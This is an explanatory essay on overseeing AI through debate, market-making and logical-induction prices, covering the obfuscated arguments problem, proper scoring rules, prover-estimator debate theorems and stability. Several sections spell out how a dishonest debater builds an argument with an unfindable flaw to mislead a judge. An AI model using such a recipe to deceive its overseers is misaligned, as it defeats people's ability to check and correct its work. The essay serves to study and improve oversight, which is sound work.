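# Market making and logical-induction prices as alternatives to debate for overseeing AI

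## Debate, flaws that cannot be found, and probabilities as prices

AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, is a method for overseeing AI systems whose work is too long or too difficult for people to check. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question before a judge, either a human or a weaker model standing in for one, and training rewards each system according to the judge's verdict. Proponents hope that lying takes more work than refuting a lie, so that the judge can recognise a correct answer they could never have found alone. Debate is part of a field called scalable oversight, which tries to use a small amount of human judgement to oversee a large amount of machine work.

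Another group of proposals borrows from betting markets. AI traders move the probability of a claim up or down, and each profits by moving it toward the value at which somebody later settles the claim. Trading stops when no trader can profit from moving the probability further. A known problem for debate since 2020 is that a false conclusion may rest on a long argument in which nobody, including the honest side, can find the mistake. Both debate and trading can be tried on this problem.

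### Recursive debate

Most versions of debate work by dividing a large claim into smaller subclaims. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from programming. One AI writes a large software change and a second AI reviews it. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The coder traces the function through that input to show that the value is right. The reviewer points to a library call in the trace and claims that the library behaves differently. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that production runs a different version. A human can look up the version number in a minute, without reading the change itself.

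The 2024 post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the general procedure. The first debater writes down the steps it took to reach its answer. The second debater claims that one of the steps is wrong. The first debater then breaks that step into smaller ones, the second disputes one of those, and they repeat this until the disputed step is small enough for the judge to decide. The first debater wins if that step is correct, and the second wins otherwise.

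The saving can be very large. If every claim in an argument splits into two subclaims, ten levels deep, the argument ends in 1,024 elementary steps. A debate follows only one path through them, so the debaters write out twenty statements and the judge rules on one. Irving and colleagues proved in 2018 that debate lets a judge with modest computing power settle problems far beyond what it could solve alone. Formally, a judge that runs in polynomial time can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

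The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who always know which step to attack. A real debater may know that the conclusion is false without knowing where the argument went wrong, and then it has to guess which path to take through the tree.

### The obfuscated arguments problem

This difficulty came to light in experiments that Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020), in which human debaters argued before human judges over physics questions about such things as icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Early judges, hired through an online platform, were often inattentive, so the researchers added a screening test. It admitted people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. This gave the debates careful judges who knew less physics than the debaters, as the theory requires.

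Much of the work went into closing loopholes. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, so the researchers imposed a fixed format of claims and objections. Some debaters made a vague statement early and later gave it whichever meaning suited them. To prevent this, the researchers introduced cross-examination, in which an opponent may question a copy of the debater that was saved when it made the statement and has not seen what followed. When the debaters were human, a teammate who had read only the earlier part of the debate played the copy. The researchers also added rules for scoring stated probabilities and for making one answer conditional on another.

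Even after all of this, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. In the recipe Barnes and Christiano describe, the debater starts with the answer to be defended and chooses a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The subclaim must be substantial enough that assuming it helps the case, and it must sound like something an honest debater would bring up. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, then defends each of those two statements in the same way. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected a stock of useful false assumptions. This kind of argument, in which both sides know there is a flaw but neither can find it with reasonable effort, is called an obfuscated argument.

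A long honest argument can look the same to the judge as a dishonest one. When the argument is dishonest, the honest debater objects that there must be an error somewhere but can attach only a small probability of error to each step. The dishonest debater makes the same objection when the argument is sound. Spot checks hardly help, because every step in the honest argument is correct and so is almost every step in the dishonest one. A judge who accepts any argument in which nobody has shown a flaw will accept obfuscated ones, but a judge who demands proof that no flaw exists will reject sound arguments for being long.

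Barnes and Christiano looked for a feature that would distinguish dishonest arguments from honest ones. They noticed that a dishonest argument does not follow the reasoning that actually led the debater to its belief. But honest arguments often fail that test too, because an expert who relies on trained intuition has to rebuild the case in small steps for a layperson. Length was not a reliable sign either, since two honest argument trees already had about 30 nodes each when the researchers had expanded them less than halfway. The largest disagreement at the bottom of these trees was between roughly 100% and 96%, and a judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a single step to side with the honest debater, which the researchers thought was probably unreasonable to ask.

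The honest debater could instead argue that the opponent's case has this suspicious character, as a commenter on the post proposed. The reply there was that the grounds for suspicion may be hard to explain to a judge. A physicist who has solved hundreds of problems may feel that one approach will get messy and another will stay clean, but that feeling is not an argument a layperson can follow. The debater could also try to show that its opponent ought to be able to point to a flaw if one existed. If that works, the opponent's failure to find one counts in the argument's favour. But often the honest debater does not know whether its opponent could find such a flaw, or knows it only from experience.

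It is unclear how much the experiments prove, because the write-up gives no win rates. Its evidence is the argument trees and the researchers' judgement that they could build such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. Nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could spot the errors in the trees. The tactic was also less clearly useful in free-form debate, where a dishonest debater has many easier tricks. However, the participants arrived at obfuscation without being told to look for it, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues take this as a sign that training may drift toward it in some settings.

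### The RSA-2048 illustration

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with a simple example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two primes that RSA Laboratories published as a factoring challenge. Suppose the debaters argue over whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater uses a standard test to show that the number is composite, and supplies a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below some number X and also that it has none above X, choosing X so that the two claims look about equally likely.

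The honest debater knows that at least one of the claims is false, but to say which, the debater would need to know something about where the factors lie. Anyone who could reliably tell which claim is false for every X could find a factor by repeated halving, in about a thousand rounds. So the honest debater can only insist that one of the two claims must be wrong, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the proof behind the test.

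The illustration works only as long as the factors are unknown, and as of early December 2026 nobody has published them. The record for numbers of this type is a much smaller 270-digit challenge number, whose two prime factors were found on 19 September with Anthropic's AI model Claude and are given by Weis (2026) in *RSA-896*. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reported that RSA-2048 remained out of reach for non-quantum computers. At the end of November Germany's cybersecurity agency was examining a claim that somebody had cracked RSA-2048, but Paganini (2026), in *BSI Reviews Unproven RSA-2048 Cracking Claim*, found no public evidence for it. Some doubt remains because Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reported that on 3 December a British official confirmed a new and valid discovery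 affecting encryption now in use but would not name the algorithms. Two days later, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, concluded that the word "cracked" went too far.

Barnes and Christiano do not think this particular case would defeat a debate. The honest debater could explain that checking a proof about a primality test is much easier than factoring a huge number, so failing to find a mistake is some evidence that there is none in the first case, but very little evidence in the second. They add that mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years, which suggests the contrast will not always be so clear.

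### The 1,024-step argument

A construction in formal logic, also from Barnes and Christiano, removes the visible difference between the two sides and makes the problem exact. A dishonest debater has to defend a false claim F. The debater picks an unrelated proposition A that everyone considers 50% likely and asserts two things:

- (1) A
- (2) A ⇒ F, that is, "A implies F"

Together these imply F, so the reasoning is valid. In logic an implication is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Since F is false, (2) is false if A is true, and (1) is false if A is false. So exactly one of the two is false, and to find out which, we have to know whether A is true.

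The debater now splits each statement again, with fresh propositions B and C that are also 50% likely:

- (1.1) B ⇒ A
- (1.2) (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A
- (2.1) C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- (2.2) (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

The first pair proves (1) and the second pair proves (2). If A is true, then (1.1) and (1.2) are both true, because an implication with a true second part always holds. The error is then in the second pair, and which member fails depends on C. If A is false, then A ⇒ F is true, so the second pair holds, and which member of the first pair fails depends on B.

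| Truth of A | Deciding proposition | The one false statement |
|---|---|---|
| A true | C true | (2.1) |
| A true | C false | (2.2) |
| A false | B true | (1.1) |
| A false | B false | (1.2) |

If the debaters treat A, B and C as independent coin tosses, each row has a probability of one quarter.

The same move works at any depth. One can defend any statement X by choosing a new proposition B and asserting B ⇒ X and (B ⇒ X) ⇒ X. Both are true if X is true, and exactly one is false if X is false. Repeating this for ten levels gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 statements at the bottom, which rest on 1,023 auxiliary propositions. If the original statement is false, exactly one of the 1,024 statements is false, with a probability of 1/1,024 for each. This is the 1,024-step argument used as the running example, with the added assumption that the judge can check any single step with some effort.

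A judge who checks ten steps at random finds the error about 1% of the time, and needs 512 checks for an even chance of finding it. The honest debater does no better, because at every fork the two halves look equally likely to contain the error. The probabilities of the individual steps are also misleading. Each step is true with probability 1,023/1,024, or about 99.9%. Multiplying these probabilities as if the steps were independent would give the whole argument a 37% chance of being sound, but the honest debater knows that the chance is zero.

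Random checking does work on robust arguments, whose conclusions can withstand some false steps. If a conclusion fails only when at least 100 of the argument's 1,024 steps are false, 50 random checks would catch a bad argument more than 99% of the time. The same 50 checks would catch a single false step about 5% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore concluded that debate can be trusted when arguments are robust or short enough to search in full, but they believed that many important decisions allow neither kind of argument.

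The formal version is a little artificial, because its statements grow as they nest. Without abbreviations, the longest of the 1,024 would contain 1,535 letters standing for propositions. The formal version proves that arguments of this shape exist, but the evidence that people can write them in ordinary sentences still comes from the physics debates.

### Scoring rules

The honest debater facing the 1,024-step argument can still report that F is false and that each step is very probably true. But a contest with one winner handles probabilities badly. Suppose a claim is 98% likely to be true, and the honest debater says so while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the winner is whoever assigned the higher probability to the actual outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time.

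A proper scoring rule repairs this. It is a payment for a forecast that is highest in expectation when the forecaster reports what it believes. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who reports a probability r receives ln r if the claim turns out true and ln(1 − r) if it turns out false. These numbers are never positive, so in practice one adds a constant. A forecaster who believes the probability is p expects

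p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r),

and this expression is largest at r = p. The Brier rule, which takes its name from the meteorologist Glenn Brier, charges a penalty equal to the squared distance between the report and the outcome, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The expected penalty comes to (r − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest at r = p as well.

With the claim that is 98% likely, the two reports earn the following on average:

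| Report | Expected logarithmic score (higher is better) | Expected Brier penalty (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | −0.098 | 0.0196 |
| 99.99% | −0.184 | 0.0200 |

Honest forecasts score better on average under both rules, but the logarithmic rule penalizes the exaggeration much more heavily. A forecaster who said 99.99% loses 9.2 points under that rule in the rare case where the claim is false, while under the Brier rule the exaggeration lowers the average score by only 0.0004. For one step of the 1,024-step argument, claiming certainty instead of 1,023/1,024 lowers the average Brier score by less than a millionth of a point. The logarithmic penalty for the same claim has no limit, because a forecaster who was certain of a false statement receives ln 0. The choice of rule therefore matters a good deal when the error is ignoring one small doubt among very many.

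### From scores to prices

A market rewards the same honesty through buying and selling. Suppose a share pays 1 if the claim is settled as true and nothing if it is settled as false. The share is worth 0.70 to somebody who thinks the claim is 70% likely. If it sells for 0.50, that person expects to gain 0.20 by buying, and somebody who thinks the claim is 30% likely expects to gain the same amount by selling. The price at which buyers and sellers currently balance can therefore be read as a probability.

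Markets in obscure claims have an obvious practical difficulty, which is that a trader may find nobody to trade with. The economist Robin Hanson's answer, the logarithmic market scoring rule, is an automatic market maker: an algorithm that always quotes a price and takes the other side of every trade. It amounts to a chain of forecasters who share one logarithmic scoring rule. The market opens at some probability. Anybody may replace the current probability with a new one, and after settlement each trader receives the score of the new forecast minus the score of the forecast it replaced. If a trader moved the probability of the outcome that occurs from p to p′, the payment is

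b · ln(p′/p),

where b is a constant that the market's sponsor chooses. The payment is negative if the trader moved the probability the wrong way.

Suppose b is 100 and the market opens at 0.50. A first trader raises the probability of the claim to 0.80, a second cuts it to 0.20, and the claim is then settled as false. The probability of "false" went from 0.50 to 0.20 and then to 0.80. The first trader loses 100 · ln(0.50/0.20), or about 92, and the second gains 100 · ln(0.80/0.20), or about 139. The market maker pays the difference of 47, which is what it would have paid one trader for moving the probability of "false" straight from 0.50 to 0.80. Intermediate steps cancel however many traders there are, so the market maker's loss stays below a fixed ceiling.

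Buying shares gives the same result. To raise the price from 0.50 to 0.80, the first trader buys about 139 shares. The price rises during the purchase, so the shares cost 92 in total. If the claim is true, they pay 139, for a profit of 47, which matches 100 · ln(0.80/0.50). If the claim is false, the trader loses the 92. With a larger b, a trader must risk more money to move the price by a given amount, and earns more for being right.

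A trader that acts only once does best, in expectation, by moving the price to its own belief, because it can't change the price it found and can only maximise its own score. It also has no reason to trade unless it disagrees with the current price. This seems promising for the 1,024-step argument, because a trader that knows F is false can sell shares in F and push the price toward zero without finding the bad step. In a recursive debate, an honest debater with the same knowledge would still have to guess at every fork.

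However, the trader profits only when the claim is settled. Some claims can be settled by a check that anyone can do. For example, a bet on whether the smaller factor of RSA-896 lay below a certain number could have paid out in September 2026, since anyone can multiply the two primes that Weis posted and compare the result with RSA-896. There is no similar check for F. If the judge settles the claim after reading the argument, and every step the judge checks is sound, the shares may well pay 1, and the trader who was right about F loses money. A trader who expects this will bet on the judge's opinion, whatever it knows about F.

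## Theorems about debate with probabilities on subclaims

A debater who knows that F is false but cannot find the bad step can still report a probability, and a debate can reward such reports as a market does. The researchers who ran into obfuscated arguments wrote rules for this in 2020, but these did not solve the problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later designed prover-estimator debate, in which one side only states probabilities. They proved that a dishonest opponent gains almost nothing, on average, from a flaw that neither side can find. But honest arguments must meet a condition called stability, which is very demanding for long chains of reasoning.

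### Probabilities under the 2020 rules

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, sets out the rules of the debates held in late 2019. The judge compared the two sides in the last round, and whoever won that round won the debate. An argument counted as correct if a debater could not show a flaw in it. The rules did not account for a debater who was 98% sure of something.

When debaters can state probabilities, rewarding wins encourages them to exaggerate, as with the claim that is 98% likely to be true. Barnes and Christiano therefore replaced wins with a logarithmic scoring rule, and debaters train for a high expected score. The score measures how much evidence the outcome gives for one debater's forecast over the other's.

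Barnes and Christiano also needed a rule for answers that depend on one another. Suppose a dishonest debater argues that A and B are both true and that together they refute the honest answer. The honest debater is sure of its answer on other grounds, so it knows that A and B cannot both be true, but it cannot tell which is false. If it gives each of them 50%, anyone who multiplies the two numbers will conclude that the dishonest argument has a 25% chance of being sound. Debaters therefore assume, when answering a question, that whoever asked it answered their own earlier questions correctly. The honest debater now gives A 50%, and gives B 0% on the assumption that A is true.

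Conditioning works for long arguments too. In the 1,024-step argument, the honest debater gives the first step a probability of 1,023/1,024. If the first step is true, the second has a probability of 1,022/1,023. This continues, with each step conditioned on all the earlier ones, down to 1/2 for step 1,023 and 0 for the last. The product is 0, the right probability for the whole argument, whereas multiplying the unconditional probabilities gave 37%.

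With these two rules, an honest debater can state exactly what it knows. The judge still cannot tell whether to believe it, because a dishonest debater facing a sound 1,024-step argument can give the same series of numbers.

### Prover-estimator debate, round by round

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the two AIs different jobs. The prover answers the question, breaks its answer into subclaims and chooses which subclaim to examine next. In earlier protocols, the opponent chose the subclaim and had to guess where the flaw was. The opponent is now an estimator, which only assigns probabilities. What follows describes the July 2026 version, in which every claim splits into q subclaims and the splitting goes d levels deep.

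Before the first round, the prover answers the question yes or no, and the estimator states a probability that the right answer is yes. A trusted random draw then comes up yes with that probability and no otherwise. If the draw matches the prover's answer, the prover earns a small opening reward of 1/ρ^(d+1), where ρ measures stability and is usually larger than 1. The opening reward is therefore larger on average when the estimator gives more probability to the prover's answer.

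Each round then has five steps:

1. The prover calls the estimator's current probability too high, about right or too low. These calls count as s = −1, 0 or +1.
2. The prover breaks the current claim into q subclaims. An agreed rule, such as "all must be true" or "most must be true", derives the truth of the claim from the truth of the subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a joint distribution, which is a probability for each of the 2^q combinations of true and false subclaims.
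4. A random draw from this distribution selects one combination, and the agreed rule turns it into a value M for the claim, 1 for true and 0 for false. If the estimator's earlier probability for the claim was p, the estimator pays the prover r^k · s · (M − p), where r = 1/ρ.
5. The prover chooses one subclaim. The probability that the joint distribution gives to this subclaim becomes the estimator's current probability for the next round.

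The payment in step 4 compares the estimator's probability for a claim with the probability implied by its estimates for the subclaims. If the estimator gave the claim 90% but its subclaim probabilities imply only 30%, a prover who said 90% was too high gains 0.6 on average, multiplied by the stakes r^k. A prover who makes a wrong call loses money. The round number k counts down from d, so the stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round.

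At the bottom of the debate, the judge checks a small piece of the evidence directly. The prover again calls the estimator's probability too high or too low, and the payment is s · (J − p), where J is 1 if the judge finds the claim true and 0 otherwise. The protocol obtains the evidence by running the prover afresh without showing it the debate, so a dishonest prover can't tailor its evidence to the branch under examination.

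### Completeness and soundness

A debate protocol needs to guarantee completeness, meaning that an honest prover does well against any opponent, and soundness, meaning that a dishonest prover does badly against a good opponent. V denotes the prover's total reward on a question x, A(x) denotes the prover's answer, and L(x) denotes the correct answer.

For completeness, the prover must be able to answer every subclaim that its decomposition produces, and the decomposition must be stable. If each of these conditions fails on at most a share γ of questions, then an honest prover has, on all but 2γ of them, an expected reward of

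E[V] ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1),

however much computing power the estimator has.

To see why, suppose the claim is that a product passed at least two of three safety tests, but it failed all three. The honest prover answers no, and a dishonest estimator gives yes a probability of 90%. The prover calls this too high and names the three tests as subclaims. To avoid an immediate loss, the estimator has to put a total of 90% on combinations in which the product passed at least two tests, for example 30% on each pair. Each test then has a 60% probability of having been passed. The prover takes one test into the next round, where the estimator's error falls from 0.9 to 0.6 but the stakes grow by a factor of 1.5, the value of ρ for this claim. Since 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9, the estimator has postponed its loss without reducing it.

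The general proof adds up such trades. Let e_k be the error in the probability that the estimator brings into round k. By stability, errors of at most e_(k−1) in the subclaims can move the claim at most ρ·e_(k−1) away from the truth, so in round k the estimator gains at most

r^k (ρ·e_(k−1) − e_k) = r^(k−1)·e_(k−1) − r^k·e_k.

Summed over all rounds, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving e_0 − r^d·e_d. The judge's check then subtracts e_0 from the estimator's reward. The false opening estimate had raised its opening reward by r^(d+1)·e_d, so its overall gain from lying is at most −(r^d − r^(d+1))·e_d, which is a loss whenever ρ is above 1.

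For soundness, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that for every prover there is an estimator, not vastly larger than the prover, that keeps the prover's average reward down to

E[V] ≤ P[A(x) = L(x)]/ρ^(d+1) + η.

A prover that is right on 70% of questions can therefore earn at most 70% of what an honest prover is guaranteed, plus a margin η that the estimator can shrink by using more computation. This bound holds even without stability or answerable subclaims. If an honest prover cannot find a stable argument, the protocol may fail to reward a correct answer, but it still does not reward lying.

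Together, the two results describe what training should lead to if the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator then finds its best reply (a Stackelberg game). If the conditions for completeness hold on nearly all questions and η is small enough, then at equilibrium the prover answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly, where ε is the chosen tolerance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating the estimator several times for each update of the prover. They add that a developer can tell from the prover's average payoff whether training has succeeded, because the payoff falls below a known threshold without stable, answerable arguments.

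All of this holds on average over many questions. On any single question a dishonest prover may come out ahead.

### How the estimator finds its probabilities

An estimator facing an obfuscated argument cannot work out which subclaims are true. It needs only probabilities that the prover cannot tell from the truth. Formally, let h(x) be the estimator's distribution, and let f be a test that looks at the question, at one set of answers z and at the estimator's probabilities, and returns a number between −1 and 1. The estimator's probabilities are indistinguishable from the truth, up to δ, if for every test f in a certain class

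| E[f(x, z, h(x))] with z the true answers − E[f(x, z, h(x))] with z drawn from h(x) | < δ.

The class contains all small computations that query the prover a few times, including those that compute the prover's rewards. So if no test in the class can find a difference larger than δ, the prover cannot earn much more than δ in any round. The estimator's probabilities are then similar to market prices that no trader of the prover's size can beat.

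The proof builds such an estimator by repeated correction, starting with equal probability on every combination of answers. Suppose the estimator assigns 90% probability to each subclaim of some recognisable type, but only 60% of them are true. A prover that always called these estimates too high would gain 0.3 on average. The construction finds a test that exposes the gap, shifts the probabilities slightly in the direction given by the test, and then looks for another test. A standard result about online gradient descent limits the number of corrections to the order of 2^q/δ².

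The cost follows from the size of the distribution. Each correction involves 2^q combinations of answers, which brings the total to about 2^(2q)/δ², and producing a probability for every combination multiplies this by another 2^q. With the cost of the tests, the bound on the estimator's size becomes

O(q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η²),

where n is the length of the question. Every additional subclaim makes the estimator more than eight times as expensive.

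| Subclaims per step, q | q · 2^(3q) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 128 |
| 3 | 1,536 |
| 5 | 163,840 |
| 10 | about 10.7 billion |

For this reason Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat q as a small constant. The margin η also raises the bound, because it has to be smaller than the honest prover's reward of 1/ρ^(d+1). Substituting η = ε/ρ^(d+1), as their equilibrium theorem does, multiplies the bound by ρ^(2d+2)/ε². The bound then grows more slowly with depth than the full tree of q^d claims does only if ρ² is less than q.

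These figures are upper limits from one construction, and a trained network might need far less. A more serious limitation is that nobody can carry out the construction, since each correction requires the true answers. The proof shows that a small enough estimator exists, but not that training will find one. Guan and Hou have run a training experiment with this kind of debate.

In the simplest obfuscated argument, the prover offers q subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side can do better than guess which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 1/q chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true one, where the estimate is off by only 1/q. After another round of the same tactic, the estimate is off by at most 1/q². Since rewards are proportional to the error, the prover gains very little.

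### Stability

Stability limits how much small errors in the subclaims can affect the conclusion. The decomposition is ρ-stable if the conclusion is wrong with a probability of at most ρ·ε whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with a probability of at most ε. This must hold for every ε and every joint distribution of the answers, so the definition covers the worst possible correlations between errors.

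Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a claim that most published studies find a drug effective, when two thirds of them do. A sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If a random quarter of the favourable studies is wrong, each has an error probability of 1/4 and the claim is certain to fail. The claim's probability of failing is then four times each favourable study's error probability, and no other pattern of errors gives a higher ratio, so ρ = 4.

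A plain conjunction of q steps, where the conclusion needs every step and all of them are true, has ρ = q. If one step is picked at random and made false, each step is wrong with a probability of only 1/q, but the conclusion is always wrong, so ρ is at least q. It is also at most q, because the chance that at least one step is wrong is never greater than the sum of the separate chances, q·ε.

The value of ρ depends on the margin by which the evidence supports a claim. If 50 of 99 studies favour the drug, one bad study among those 50 reverses the majority, and ρ is 50.

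An honest prover can sometimes make a fragile argument stable by collecting many independent pieces of evidence for each claim and taking a majority vote, an idea that goes back to John von Neumann's work on error correction. The protocol does not check that the evidence is independent, and ten studies that share one faulty dataset are worth little more than one. If stability comes from this voting, safety also depends on the evidence being independent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debate might treat precise and fuzzy claims differently, with machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on noisy evidence.

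### What stability is worth

Training needs a noticeable difference between the rewards for honest and dishonest answers. If one lie is hidden among q^d bottom claims, an opponent that picks its path at random catches it with probability 1/q^d. A protocol no better than this gives almost no training signal for large arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a reward difference on the order of 1/ρ^d for their protocol, although the reward guaranteed to an honest prover is smaller by another factor of ρ.

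With q = 10 and d = 3, there are 1,000 claims at the bottom. If each claim has ten true pieces of evidence and needs at least six of them, overturning it takes five failures, so ρ = 10/5 = 2. If each claim needs all ten, ρ = 10.

| Method | Guaranteed reward for honesty, 1/ρ^(d+1) | Order of the reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| Prover-estimator debate, ρ = 2 | 1/16 | 1/8 |
| Prover-estimator debate, ρ = 10 | 1/10,000 | 1/1,000 |
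| Random checking | – | 1/1,000 |

A training signal appears after roughly eight debates if ρ = 2, but after about a thousand if ρ = 10. That is as many as random checking takes, and the estimator requires additional computation. The same is true for a sound argument with the shape of the 1,024-step argument, which has ten levels of two-part conjunctions, so ρ = 2 at each level and ρ^d = 1,024.

### The 2026 correction

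The main theorem in the 2025 preprint had an error, and the July 2026 version replaces it. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives a simplified account of the original protocol, in which the estimator stated one probability for each subclaim, conditional on the earlier ones, and the growth of the stakes was a separate setting that had to exceed 2. In the corrected protocol, the estimator gives the full joint distribution, and a single number ρ determines both the stakes and the required stability. The corrected paper's introduction still mentions an older condition with two parameters. Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun probably did at least part of the repair, since the acknowledgements list grants for "JL" and "ZX", and Li and Xun hold the same grants and wrote a follow-up paper with Brown-Cohen.

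### Barnes's objection

In 2025, Beth Barnes, who had described the obfuscated arguments problem together with Christiano, said she was impressed by the technical work behind the result but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. She also found the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a bit misleading and believed the authors would change it, but the July 2026 version keeps it.

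Jacob Pfau, who has written with Irving on related problems, asked Barnes why. He raised the possibility that she already saw obfuscation as a problem only for completeness, in which case the result should still be news to most other people. Barnes answered that she had always seen it that way. A judge can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The difficulty is accepting the honest arguments that look the same, and she did not think the protocol solved the examples in the 2020 post. As she understood the stability condition, it excluded any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. The corrected definition admits such arguments, but they give no advantage over random checking, so her point still largely holds.

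Barnes saw some hope that obfuscation is rare in practice, because her recipe for building obfuscated arguments may fail for many propositions, or because debaters may usually have a short and stable argument for whatever they know. She conceded that the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. As a counterexample to this hope, she cited unsupervised translation, in which a model learns to translate without seeing paired texts. She also hoped for a protocol that can recognise when the debaters would easily find the faulty branch if there were one. They can do this for a proof about a primality test, because they have mathematical concepts that quickly show whether a lemma is right, but they have no comparable concepts for locating a number's factors.

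Irving agreed with her assessment. He wanted more experiments with human participants and with datasets built to provoke obfuscated arguments, because most later studies of scalable oversight had been too weak to detect the problem. Barnes added that such experiments should aim for correct answers with very high reliability rather than a statistically significant improvement over a baseline. To test how often stable arguments exist, Pfau proposed using questions such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. Only the debaters would see the proof, so they would have to argue from what makes a proof natural.

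Irving also specified that an honest argument must be stable and compact, and that the prover must know the answers to its own subclaims. Without that last requirement, one could use algebra to rewrite almost any problem into one with plenty of independent evidence that the prover couldn't evaluate.

Another commenter asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator does not. Irving replied that the protocol depends on "some kind of 'B knows what A knows' invariant", where B is the estimator and A is the prover. Developers could approximate this by using similar models for both roles and letting the estimator read the prover's thoughts or context. The guarantee no longer holds if the prover is a much stronger model than the estimator.

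### A lower limit for every protocol

Brown-Cohen and colleagues had left open whether debate needs stability. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gave much of the answer. It starts from the fact that ρ equals fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from the theory of computation that measures how easily scattered errors can reverse a conclusion.

This gave them a simpler protocol in which nobody states a probability. The first debater splits a claim into subclaims and declares each one true or false. The second debater computes ρ for the result, and the first loses immediately if ρ exceeds an agreed limit. Otherwise the second debater draws one subclaim at random, with weights that depend only on the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim. For the claim that needs six of ten pieces of evidence, all ten get the same weight.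 If that claim is false but the first debater says that all ten pieces hold, at least five of them are false, so the draw picks a false one at least half the time. If the claim needs all ten, as few as one may be false, in which case the draw picks it only one time in ten.

Over d levels, the second debater catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρ^d. This holds for each individual question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. The second debater also avoids the 2^(3q) overhead, because it never has to judge whether a subclaim is true. Probabilities on subclaims are therefore unnecessary for this class of problems.

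Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it learns about the bottom claims only by asking the judge. To reach the right verdict with probability at least 1 − ε, whether or not the argument is sound, such a protocol must ask the judge at least (1 − 2ε)·ρ^d questions. For an argument shaped like the 1,024-step one, 90% reliability requires asking about at least 820 of the steps. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) uses a single prover and a verifier, with no opponent. Its method works when a small share of wrong answers at the bottom would not change the conclusion (a condition this kind of argument fails), or when the judge's answers follow a simple algebraic pattern.

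The limit also applies to a market if the traders know nothing about the steps except what the judge tells them. In Li and colleagues' model, the opponent and the judge start with only the argument and learn everything else by asking about its steps. A trader who, like the honest debater, has other reasons to think F is false brings in information that this model leaves out.

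## Theorems about logical induction: prices that no efficient trader can exploit

A trader may have good reasons to think that F is false long before anybody can prove it. To use such reasons, a market needs sensible prices for claims that are already true or false but that nobody has settled yet. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, defined what makes such prices good and gave an algorithm that produces them. Their work is pure mathematics and involves no debaters or judge. They proved that if no efficient trader can make unlimited profits from a set of prices, the prices eventually become logically consistent with one another. When no such trader can tell the true claims in a series from the false ones, the prices approach the share of the claims that are true. Neither result gives a useful limit on how long this takes, and the algorithm is far too slow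 to run.

### Uncertainty about logical facts

Standard probability theory handles uncertainty about coin tosses well, but it doesn't allow uncertainty about the results of calculations. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, but nobody has computed it. The laws of probability require a claim to be at least as likely as any claim that implies it. In logic, a true claim is implied by every other claim, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7. Anyone who obeys these laws must therefore be as sure that the digit is a 7 as they are that 1 + 1 = 2.

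The classic argument for these laws goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. If someone's probabilities break the laws, a bookmaker can offer them a set of bets that look fair to them but lose them money whatever happens. A bookmaker who knows a single logical fact that the other person lacks can do the same, so only someone who knew all of logic would be safe. Garrabrant and colleagues relaxed this standard by considering only betting strategies that a computer can work out in polynomial time and by tolerating limited losses.

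### Shares, theorems and traders

On each day n, the market lists a price P_n(φ) between 0 and 1 for every sentence φ of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. As before, a share of φ pays 1 if φ is true.

A deductive process settles the shares. It is a program that publishes growing sets of theorems D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on. For example, D_n may contain every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. The value of a share in a claim is open until the process has proved or refuted the claim. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value a trader's holdings in every world where all the published theorems are true. A world here is an assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence, consistent with the meanings of "and", "or" and "not".

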